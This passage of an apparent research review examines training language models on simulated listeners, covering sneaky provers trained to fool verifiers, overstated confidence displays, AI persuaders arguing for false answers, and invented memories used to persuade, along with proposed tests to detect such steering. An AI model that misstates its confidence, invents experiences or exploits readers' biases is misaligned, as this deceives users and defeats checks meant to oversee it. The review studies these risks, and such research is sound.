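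Another approach is to train the listener on attempts to fool it. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems while a smaller model, the verifier, judged the solutions. The prover got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when its role was "helpful", and with wrong solutions when its role was "sneaky". At the start of each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those from provers in earlier rounds.

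Over the rounds, provers needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. The verifier's size made a large difference:

- With about 1% of the prover's training compute, the verifier resisted every new attack after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps.
- With 0.1%, some attacks continued to succeed until late in training.
- With 0.01%, training became unstable.
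- A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes.

The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people judged them less accurately. When training included the verifier, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. However, this prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

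*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The rewriting preserved accuracy and seemed to make the solutions clearer, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

Over the rounds, people also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may have been flawed. Training the verifier to resist deception also trained the prover to deceive, and the same network played both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on the prompt. A developer would need to keep the sneaky role out of any model it released.

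It is harder to see how this would work for confidence. If a helpful speaker claims to remember a fact from school in 80% of its right answers, and a misleading speaker makes the same claim in 80% of its wrong ones, the claim carries no information. A retrained listener should then ignore it, and the speaker no longer has a reason to make it up. But the misleading speaker can copy "I'm 95% sure" just as easily, so the listener would also learn to ignore stated confidence, which listener-aware training is meant to teach the speaker to convey. Mathematical solutions are harder to fake because a wrong one usually contains an error that a careful reader can find.

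### The dilemma of realistic listeners

A more direct remedy is to make the simulated reader behave like a person. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 categories of realistic user behavior. Compared with otherwise identical training, this raised the score on one test of simulated users from 73.9 to 80.2, with smaller gains on two others. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when a judge model has trouble telling its replies from a real user's. The paper warns that the simulator might learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, just as a speaker can exploit those of a simulated reader.

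These methods make a simulator talk like a person, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained models to revise their beliefs as people do, following equations for cautious, motivated and overreacting readers. Each model read evidence from trials at London's Old Bailey court and earned more reward the closer its belief came to the one the equation gave. Training cut the average error across three models by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on only one family of equations did worse on others, especially motivated reasoning.

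The equations also helped predict real decisions. The researchers fitted one equation to the verdicts in 446 court sessions and gave the result to language models as instructions. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts more often than when they had only a persona description, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%.

Cheng and colleagues then used simulated readers to train models to argue for the prosecution, which gains from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Models trained on a more realistic mixture of readers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on readers who reason correctly. The advantage remained when GPT-5-mini was the reader.

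The researchers' case studies suggest that these models learned to emphasize causal links, anticipate counterarguments and handle weak evidence more carefully. All of this can be honest, but one reader in the mixture gives evidence more weight when the speaker claims links that connect it into a causal story, so a speaker could also gain by claiming links that don't exist.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that a perfectly rational simulated listener does not capture much of how people are persuaded. In its most natural experiment, OpenAI's o3 persuaded people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. Both often persuaded people in ways that would not have worked on a rational program. Training a speaker on such a program would not reward these techniques, but training it on a lifelike reader would.

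If the simulated listener is unrealistic, the speaker can exploit its artificial quirks, and the speaker's calibration may not carry over to people. A more lifelike listener has fewer of these quirks, but it exposes the speaker to real human biases, and what the speaker learns from them will work on people.

Correlation neglect, one of the biases that Cheng and colleagues modeled, shows what an outcome-anchored reward does in this situation. A reader with this bias treats repeated evidence as new. Suppose she starts at 50%, and a newspaper report justifies raising that to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2. The speaker is 70% sure, partly for reasons it can't put into words. It can mention the report once, or twice as though it came from two separate sources.

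| Times the speaker presents the report | Biased reader's belief | Speaker's expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60% | −0.632 |
| Twice | 69% | −0.611 |
| Three times | 77% | −0.624 |

The speaker does best by presenting the same evidence twice. This is steering, because the repetition adds no evidence, but it makes the reader's belief more accurate. The log score limits the repetition, since a third mention raises her belief too far. Under an approval reward that grows with her belief, the speaker would keep repeating itself. A reader who recognized the repetition would stay at 60%, so training on her would give the speaker no reason to repeat itself.

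A developer could train the speaker on a simulated reader who reasons correctly and use simulated readers with human biases only for testing. The speaker would learn less about those biases, but it would also leave many real readers with less accurate beliefs than if it had trained on the biased readers. The separation is also hard to maintain, because if the developer trains many versions and keeps the one that does best with the biased readers, that choice favors speakers that happen to exploit their biases.

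## Studies of how people read confidence and respond to persuasion

In theory, a speaker rewarded according to a biased reader's belief does best by misstating its confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues got the same result with real people. They modeled how people use advice, searched for the displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate, and found that it overstated the actual confidence.

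### An overstated display that improved people's answers

Each participant answered 32 two-option questions from one of four tasks: dating a painting, recognizing a US city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in Reddit comments, or guessing a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. Their pay increased with confidence in a right answer and decreased with confidence in a wrong one.

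The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, used in place of an AI model's advice. The researchers told participants it was about 80% accurate. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, so it was roughly calibrated to begin with.

| Task | People alone | People after seeing the advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
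| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

People would have done better to copy the advice, but they changed their answers only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks on several thousand responses, one to predict whether a person would react to the advice at all and the other to predict how far she would move. They used this model of behavior to choose a new display. If $A$ is the log odds that the advice gives to one of the two answers, the displayed probability of that answer is

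$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A|+\beta)}}$$

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the advice unchanged. A larger β raises the minimum displayed confidence, and at β = 1 the display never gives the favored answer less than 73%. The researchers chose the α and β that minimized the log loss of the person's predicted final answer. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so this objective is close to that of linguistic calibration. The best setting had a large β, which suggests that advice that looked unsure helped people little, whatever information it contained.

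Their theoretical analysis explains how a proper score can favor overstating confidence. Suppose a person follows advice only when it is more than ten points more confident than she is. She is 55% sure of an answer, and the advice correctly gives the same answer a 64% chance. If the display shows 64%, she ignores it and stays at 55%, for an expected log score of −0.670. If it shows 66%, she adopts that figure, and her expected score rises to −0.654. For someone who trusts advice too readily, the best display can understate confidence instead.

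The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and showed each either the original or the adjusted advice. The adjusted advice improved accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. In the UK, where nobody had helped fit the display, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. Neither figure is precise, because each UK task had only 50 participants across both versions, but the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant across the combined US and UK samples.

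A smaller test on paintings suggests why the fitted display worked. One group saw a marker that always sat near the end of the scale, so it showed the recommended answer but not the level of confidence in it. After adjustment for people's starting answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, 28.5 with the fitted display and 19.0 with the calibrated advice. People did about as well without information about confidence as with the fitted display, so the gain seems to have come from getting them to follow good advice more often rather than helping them tell good advice from bad.

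This is direct evidence that a reward for accurate human decisions can favor misstated confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the AI in their experiments "can mislead the user", and they don't propose the method for practical use.

The result depends on the advice being more accurate than the recipients' own judgments. The gains were largest on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate. In simulations, reducing the advice's accuracy from 85% to 75% cut the gain from 3.1 points to 0.7. An overstated confidence display also pushes people harder towards the wrong answer when the advice is wrong, so it could do more harm than good with weaker advice or expert users.

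Each person also took part in a single session and never learned whether a particular piece of advice was right, so participants had no chance to notice the exaggeration and start discounting it. If they did discount it, the display would have to exaggerate further to have the same effect, and would then mislead newcomers even more. The researchers adjusted only two numbers, whereas a language model trained on the same target could also change its tone or invent a reason.

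### How people and models read words of confidence

People who use a language model mostly read sentences, and the confidence those sentences convey strongly affects them. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probabilities. Readers' confidence followed the wording for all three models, even though the wording was unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

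The researchers then selected the responses whose wording already matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence in these responses was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate. Most readers knew little about the subjects. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't help readers much if they have no better one. A trainer who scored only these readers' decisions would have seen no benefit from the honest wording.

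A simulated listener has to interpret such wording as people do. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* tests this by comparing people's ratings of how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, with models' ratings. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error.

| Reader | Typical error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, simple prompt | 17.3 points |
| GPT-5, prompt from earlier studies | 16.7 points |
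| GPT-5, simple prompt | 13.5 points |
| Small model trained on labels from language models | 9.2 points |
| Small model trained on human ratings | 7.1 points |

An error of 13.5 points would matter in training. Suppose a simulated reader takes a phrase to mean 70%, while people take it to mean 83.5%. A speaker trained on the simulated reader would attach the phrase to answers that are right 70% of the time. People who adopted the confidence they read would have an expected log score of −0.667. Readers who took the phrase to mean 70% would score −0.611, and readers who learned nothing and stayed at 50% would score −0.693, so the misreading removes about two thirds of the benefit. An error of 7 points in the same direction would remove only about a sixth, which is a good reason to train simulated readers on human ratings.

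The gap is probably wider for individual readers. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level of confidence, about a quarter of the 50,000 they had collected, which removed much of the disagreement among people. Only 64 of the remaining 1,622 sentences expressed high confidence, so the test is also a poor measure of how models read the wording an overselling speaker would use.

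Duan and colleagues compared how people understand phrases that express confidence with how GPT-4o uses them. They fitted a value to each phrase from how often GPT-4o was right when it used that phrase in its answers to science questions.

| Phrase | Human interpretation | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
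| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

A person who gave GPT-4o's "very likely" its usual meaning would be overconfident by about 50 points, and GPT-4o's answers were right more often when it said "I think" than when it said "almost certain". The fitted values are rough, and the value of zero for "likely" is probably based on few answers. The values also measure how GPT-4o uses these words, not how it would interpret them in someone else's text.

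A simulated reader that interprets "very likely" as people do would penalize a speaker for using the phrase in this way. But if the reader had learned the phrase's meaning from the speaker's own record, it would not penalize the speaker, and the phrase would mislead people much as the private code in the reference game did.

Correcting how a model expresses confidence in one subject may not correct it in another. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated each model's confidence in a sentence from how consistently it gave the same information when sampled repeatedly, then averaged the confidence of the sentences containing each hedge. On new questions from the same dataset, this average differed from the model's confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different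 dataset, it differed by 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The average confidence behind different hedges fell within a narrow range, so switching hedges conveyed little. A speaker that has learned to write "probably" when it is 70% confident about trivia might use the word at a quite different level of confidence in a medical answer. A simulated reader that gave the word a fixed value wouldn't account for the change. Training on listeners' beliefs across many subjects might reduce this drift, but Liu and Cohan didn't test that.

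### Persuasion towards true and false answers

Misleading words would matter less if people could judge the content of an answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first three experiments, the assistant was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and was allowed to make false claims.

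The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. It argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the fifth question was one they had been particularly unsure about. The assistant persuaded them of its assigned answer 79% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. It succeeded 82% of the time when that answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 21 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

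The table shows how often the assistant succeeded in the fifth conversation.

| Participants' starting point | Learned the correct answers along the way | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

When participants weren't told the correct answers, they followed an assistant that had misled them four times in a row about as often as one that had always been right. Even when they were told the answers, unsure participants gave in to the consistently wrong assistant 61% of the time. They noticed that it was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

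The last two rows come from the third experiment, in which participants started with the correct answer and an average confidence of 95, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The assistant changed their minds in 42% of conversations. When participants were simply told that the other answer was correct, they changed their minds 17% of the time.

People are less indifferent to the truth than the first experiment alone suggests. AI assistants that opposed a participant's own answer succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one. These figures cover the first conversations in all four experiments and the fifth conversations in every experiment but the third. The researchers estimate that the gap grew with people's starting confidence, from about one percentage point at a confidence of 50 to 17 points at 90. It came mainly from people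 who were right to begin with. At a confidence of 90, the assistant would persuade an estimated 77% of those who were wrong and 60% of those who were right, so knowledge gave people some protection but often not enough.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 and human volunteers both played the persuader. GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of all its conversations and the volunteers in 65%. In the fifth conversation, the volunteers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones, while GPT-5's rates were 78% and 63%. People may find it harder to recognize that an answer is false when an AI argues for it, but the experiment was too small to establish that the gap between true and false answers differs between GPT-5 and the volunteers.

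All these persuaders had to win the argument whether or not their answer was true, so they resemble speakers trained on approval. An outcome-anchored reward would remove the reason to defend a false answer, but a speaker might still use false claims to defend a true one. The AI persuaders made false statements in only 7% of conversations when they argued for true answers, compared with 94% when they argued for false ones. When GPT-5 argued for true answers, its false statements were mostly wrong details inside correct arguments, such as how tall Everest would be if the Earth were the size of a billiard ball. The human volunteers made false statements in 35% of their conversations for true answers, and some invented facts.

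This is mildly reassuring, because the models were allowed to invent support and had a strong incentive to do so. But they were following a prompt, whereas training can reinforce a rare tactic if it works. Flattery and misleading statements were both associated with greater success after the researchers accounted for other features of the conversations. Neither result proves that the tactic caused the success, and raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

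### What people's own checking can catch

People might check more carefully if they were rewarded for accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this with online workers who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web for evidence, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

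| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy when the assistant was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other published figures. The assistant's conclusions helped when they were right and did serious damage when they were wrong, even though the screen warned workers that they could be wrong. Quotations alone helped and did no measurable damage. A program had confirmed that each quotation came word for word from a search result, so the assistant couldn't make one up.

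In another test, workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. The bonus seemed to make them try harder. They spent longer on each sentence, and unassisted workers scored 67.1% on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, compared with 61.4% without the bonus. But workers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted workers, so the bonus didn't reduce over-reliance. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger payments did reduce it, and the effect may depend on the task.

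Practice didn't solve the problem either. In a later round, when the workers were more skilled, seeing everything the assistant produced, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

On this evidence, developers can't count on people's own checking to limit how much an AI steers them. Checking works best when people already know the answer or can see the evidence without the AI's verdict. In LACIE's human test, people rejected more wrong answers after the model was trained, but they did so because the model had hedged.

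Feedback on the final answer would do little to counter the steering that an outcome-anchored reward leaves in place. If a speaker supports a right answer with an invented memory, the listener later learns that the answer was right, has no reason to doubt the memory, and may even trust the speaker more. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, assistants that had been right four times in a row then persuaded people of a false answer in 96% of cases, though there were only 24 such cases and the participants were unsure to begin with. Training that makes a speaker reliable also gives it such a track record, so people will be less inclined to question its occasional wrong answers or the false details in its right ones.

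## Whether leading people to true beliefs can be manipulation

Suppose a reader asks when a bridge opened, and the model correctly answers 1932. To persuade her, it also makes up a memory of reading about the opening in its grandfather's old newspaper. Her confidence in 1932 rises from 50% to 70%. An experiment could measure that change, and an answer key could confirm that it was in the right direction, but neither can settle whether the model manipulated her. That depends on whether manipulation is defined by the belief she ends up with, the method used to produce it, or the model's honesty about its own confidence.

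### Judging by the resulting belief

On one view, the model helped her, because she wanted the date and now has a better idea of it. This view draws on veritism, which Fratantonio describes as the idea that gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones is what matters from a purely epistemic standpoint.

In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) argues that scientists may sometimes tell the public things they know to be false, if this helps people grasp a more important truth. One of his examples is the "hole" in the ozone layer, which was an area where the layer had become much thinner. Another is a panel of climate scientists that hides a minor disagreement because many people wrongly take any disagreement as a sign of bad science. Lepoutre denies that telling people such falsehoods means treating them merely as tools, because understanding the larger truth helps them act on their own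 values more effectively.

The panel overstates its agreement because the public would otherwise trust the conclusion too little. This is much like adjusting stated confidence for a biased reader, as when a speaker that is 70% confident in an answer writes "90%", knowing that the reader will discount it to 70%.

Lepoutre's defense doesn't apply to the invented memory, however. It covers complex and urgent subjects on which the public is badly informed and other communicators spread confusion. The date of a bridge is not such a subject, and the model could have named a source instead of inventing a memory. He also concedes that educational falsehoods bypass people's rational scrutiny, which takes away some of their autonomy even when the benefits outweigh that loss.

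In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann (2021) argues that influencing people by non-rational means can, in the right circumstances, give them justified beliefs or even knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to the truth. Beliefs produced by a speaker trained with an outcome-anchored reward might meet that standard, because the speaker has learned to mention memories mainly when its answer is right.

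But the reader has also acquired a false belief about the memory. Suppose her probability that the model has a real memory of this kind rose from 10% to 80%. Her log score on the date has improved by ln 0.7 − ln 0.5, or 0.34, while her score on the memory has fallen from ln 0.9 to ln 0.2, a loss of 1.50. Her weighted total improves only if the memory matters less than about 22% as much to her as the date. Even someone who cares only about accuracy could therefore object to the memory, depending on which beliefs count, but the reward in listener-aware training counts only the date.

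A general policy of judging speakers by the truths they spread may also backfire. Bright (2017) argues in *On fraud* that a sincere desire to see the truth spread may lead scientists to commit more fraud. For example, a scientist who is sure of a conclusion, perhaps wrongly, might see invented data as a harmless way to convince everyone else.

### Judging by the means

Others think a true conclusion doesn't excuse a bad method. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by Google DeepMind, separates outcome harm, which comes from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harm, which comes from the method of influence. Good reasoning can cause outcome harm without process harm. In one of the paper's examples, sound arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and the child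 turns out to be allergic to it. The invented memory is the reverse case, with a good outcome and a bad process.

They define an AI's output as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behavior.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of her decision-making.

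The memory seems to meet all three, since the reader treats it as testimony when it is no evidence at all. El-Sayed and colleagues also list false authority among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion. They focus on process harm partly because it tends to cause outcome harm, since people whose reasoning has been undermined are more likely to choose badly. An outcome-anchored reward weakens the link between the two kinds of harm only for the questions a trainer checks.

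Several philosophical accounts support the same conclusion about the memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Claudia Mills's view that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and cares only about their effect. Massimo Renzo's definition explicitly includes getting someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. Michael Klenk considers manipulation a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer disregards whether a method reveals real reasons to the other person.

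Klenk's account fits listener-aware training particularly well, because a trainer who rewards only the log score ignores how the text produces the listener's belief. Under this account, we also don't need to decide whether a language model has intentions.

Other definitions do require some kind of intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) assesses AI systems on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a definition on which a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. On that definition, a memory that turned up at random would not show intent, but one that appeared mainly when readers were doubtful might. On the first paper's criteria, the bridge case would score high on incentives and covertness and low on harm.

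The law puts more weight on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The prohibition is very unlikely to cover a made-up newspaper that leads someone to the right year.

The main difficulty for this position is that non-rational influence is very common, and much of it seems harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Philosophers haven't agreed on which mental shortcuts a persuader may use. The invented memory is an easy case because it is false.

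The adjusted figure of "90%" is harder to classify. It misrepresents information, so it meets the second condition of El-Sayed and colleagues. Whether it meets the third is debatable, because it gives a skeptical reader a more accurate belief and probably leads to a better decision.

### Judging by the speaker's honesty

A third position, which settles that case, is that a speaker must tell the listener how confident it actually is. If it is 70% sure, it should say so, even if she will discount the figure and end up only 60% sure. On this view, writing "90%" to correct for her bias is dishonest, however much it helps her.

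Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about experts. John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, defends sincerity, transparency and honesty against him. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view, describing it as permitting experts to lie to sustain public trust. None of them discusses the percentages a language model gives, so applying their arguments to a speaker's credence extends them beyond their original subject.

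The extension has a good practical reason, which is that people use a stated probability for more than forming a single belief. Suppose one model thinks its answer is 70% likely to be right but writes "90%" because it expects a skeptical reader to discount the figure, while another model gives a different answer and honestly writes "80%". If the reader compares the two figures, she will choose the less reliable answer. She might also repeat "90%" to a friend who takes it literally.

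John still limits what scientists may say. He proposes that they avoid "wishful speaking", roughly making a poorly supported claim because of the benefits of people believing it. Writing "90%" for a 70% answer is a poorly supported claim, though the benefit here is a more accurate belief rather than a separate goal.

A duty to report credence is too narrow on its own. It would permit a speaker who is in fact 70% sure to say "I remember it from my grandfather's newspaper, so I'm 70% sure", even if it invented the newspaper. The speaker also has to be honest about its reasons.

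Honesty also does not guarantee accuracy, because the model's credence may be wrong. A defender of honesty can reply that developers should first correct the credence and then have the model report it. The disagreement then narrows to cases where the speaker knows how likely it is to be right but expects the reader to misuse that information.

The table applies the positions to the memory, the adjusted figure and a case of accurate emphasis. In the last case, a model that is 70% sure writes "70%" and begins with the fact that two independent archives give 1932, because readers find agreement between sources convincing.

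| Case | Accurate belief is what matters | The means matter | The speaker owes its credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented memory | Acceptable if only the date counts | Manipulative | Dishonest |
| "90%" for a 70% answer, to offset skepticism | Acceptable if it works | Disputed | Dishonest |
| Accurate emphasis on two archives | Acceptable | Rational persuasion | Honest |

The last row holds only if the model hasn't left out anything important. If a third archive gives 1931 and the model omits it, the emphasis becomes cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues also list as a mechanism of harmful persuasion.

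### Every helpful speaker anticipates the listener

The best reply to this worry is that good communication always involves predicting how people will react. Teachers choose examples their students will understand, and doctors avoid technical terms. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguing in a language or technical vocabulary the audience can't follow isn't rational persuasion and comes closer to manipulation. They also see little process harm in tailoring arguments to a particular person.

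A speaker that ignores how people will read its words can mislead them too. If it writes "very likely" for answers that are right a third of the time, having its own meaning for the phrase is no excuse. Some influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and the order may affect the patient's choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the point about unavoidable influence with an analogy. A passenger in a crowded subway car is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, the fact that every text influences its readers doesn't justify every deliberate use of that influence.

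The reply does work for phrases such as "fairly sure", which have no exact meaning apart from how readers take them. The skeptical reader is different because she understands "90%" but gives it too little weight. The speaker is predicting how she will respond to a claim she has understood, and can exploit that prediction only by making a false claim.

Another way to draw the line is to ask whether the method would still work if the reader knew about it. Alan Strudler, whom the encyclopedia quotes, describes manipulation as working only because the person doesn't know how it works. Telling the reader "I mentioned the archives first because they are the best evidence" would not make the method less effective. Telling her "I wrote 90% because you would discount it to 70%" would stop her from discounting it in the same way, and the memory would no longer persuade her once she learned that it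 was made up.

Lepoutre would object that people can reasonably welcome some deceptions, such as those behind a surprise birthday party. A reader might also agree in advance to a display that corrects for her biases. Her consent would remove much of the objection to the display, but the people in Vodrahalli and colleagues' overstated-confidence experiment did not consent, and most users of a model trained this way would not either.

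The case against the invented memory is strong, because the only clear way to defend it is to count the reader's belief about the date and ignore everything else she now believes. Accurate emphasis needs no defense, so the dispute is over the adjusted figure, where honesty and accuracy conflict. The objection from honesty seems stronger there, because one figure can't offset the biases of everyone who might read it.

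### Would the skill carry over to false beliefs?

A speaker that has learned which words make people believe true answers may also have learned which words would make them believe false ones. Training with the log score teaches it to raise and lower people's belief in an answer. A new instruction or a little more training might be enough to make it use that skill for another purpose.

How far a speaker's skill at persuasion carries over to false claims should depend on what it has learned. Skill at finding two archives that agree is of little use for defending a year that no archive supports, but a speaker can invent a memory of a grandfather's newspaper to support any year. A speaker that learned to persuade with invented memories would therefore be more dangerous than one that learned to persuade with evidence, even if both left readers with equally accurate beliefs during training.

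Experiments have shown that models can persuade people of harmful or false things without being specially trained to. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. Some assistants had instructions to push a hidden and harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with these assistants and 13% with a neutral one. Giving the assistant established psychological tactics did not significantly change how often people switched. Between 76% and 87% of people still found the manipulative assistants helpful.

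Jones and colleagues similarly found that an AI persuader did about as well with false answers as with true ones. If general-purpose models can already persuade people of false answers, listener-aware training may add little to that ability. But the models in both studies were following prompts, so the results can't show whether rewarding a speaker for producing true beliefs makes it better at producing false ones.

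An evaluator could test this directly with three copies of a model, one trained on listeners' beliefs, one trained only on correctness, and one given neither kind of training. Each copy would argue for the same wrong dates to people who didn't know the right ones, and those people would then report what they believed. If the first copy persuaded them most often, its skill at persuasion would have carried over to false claims.

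### Tests for steering

An evaluator can assess an influence without first settling the definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Anne Barnhill's argument that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature of the influence that people object to and ask whether that feature is a problem.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first condition and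 8.8% in the second.

More cues did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, both versions changed people's beliefs more than a set of information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring beliefs. The eight cues also don't include inventing an experience, so a speaker could add a made-up one to every correct answer and still get a perfect score.

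Other tests would look more directly for the steering that an outcome-anchored reward permits. In one proposed test, the evaluator replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, such as 1923 for 1932, leaves the rest of the text alone and checks whether fewer readers accept the answer. Readers must be able to open any source the text mentions, because otherwise an honest text would be just as convincing with the wrong year. Acceptance should then fall sharply if the text relies on an archive that readers can check, and hardly at all if it relies on a memory. Jones and colleagues ran a similar test by assigning persuaders true or false answers, but the persuaders wrote new arguments for each answer.

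Fact-checking supporting details is common in other settings. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims in political conversations, and Jones and colleagues looked for false statements in arguments for true answers. The proposal for listener-aware training is to check the details given in support of right answers, both before and after training. A rise in false details would suggest steering that accuracy on the main question can't reveal. Some claims can be marked false without research, such as a model's claim to remember school or a grandfather.

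Researchers have also compared models' stated confidence with estimates of their credence. To detect whether a model corrects for a reader's bias, an evaluator could vary the description of the reader, though this too is a proposal. If the model writes "70%" for a trusting reader and "90%" for a skeptical one while its credence stays the same, it is adjusting the figure to manage the reader's reaction. A change from "probably" to "fairly sure" would be weaker evidence, because readers may understand the phrases differently.

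The last test is to tell readers how the text was optimized and see whether they still hold the belief. The notice "This model was trained to leave you with accurate beliefs" could make people trust the model's claimed memory more. It would be fairer to tell them that the model has no memories and that sentences claiming them make readers more likely to accept an answer. Any warning might make people more doubtful, so the evaluator should show other readers a similar notice about an honest text and compare how much belief drops in each group.

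This test is also a proposal, though parts of it exist. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models. Akbulut and colleagues told participants the truth about the experiment after collecting their final opinions, so they could have run a simple version of the test by asking for those opinions again. Even if a belief survives disclosure, the text may still have been manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation, and nagging and guilt trips often work on people who know what is going on.
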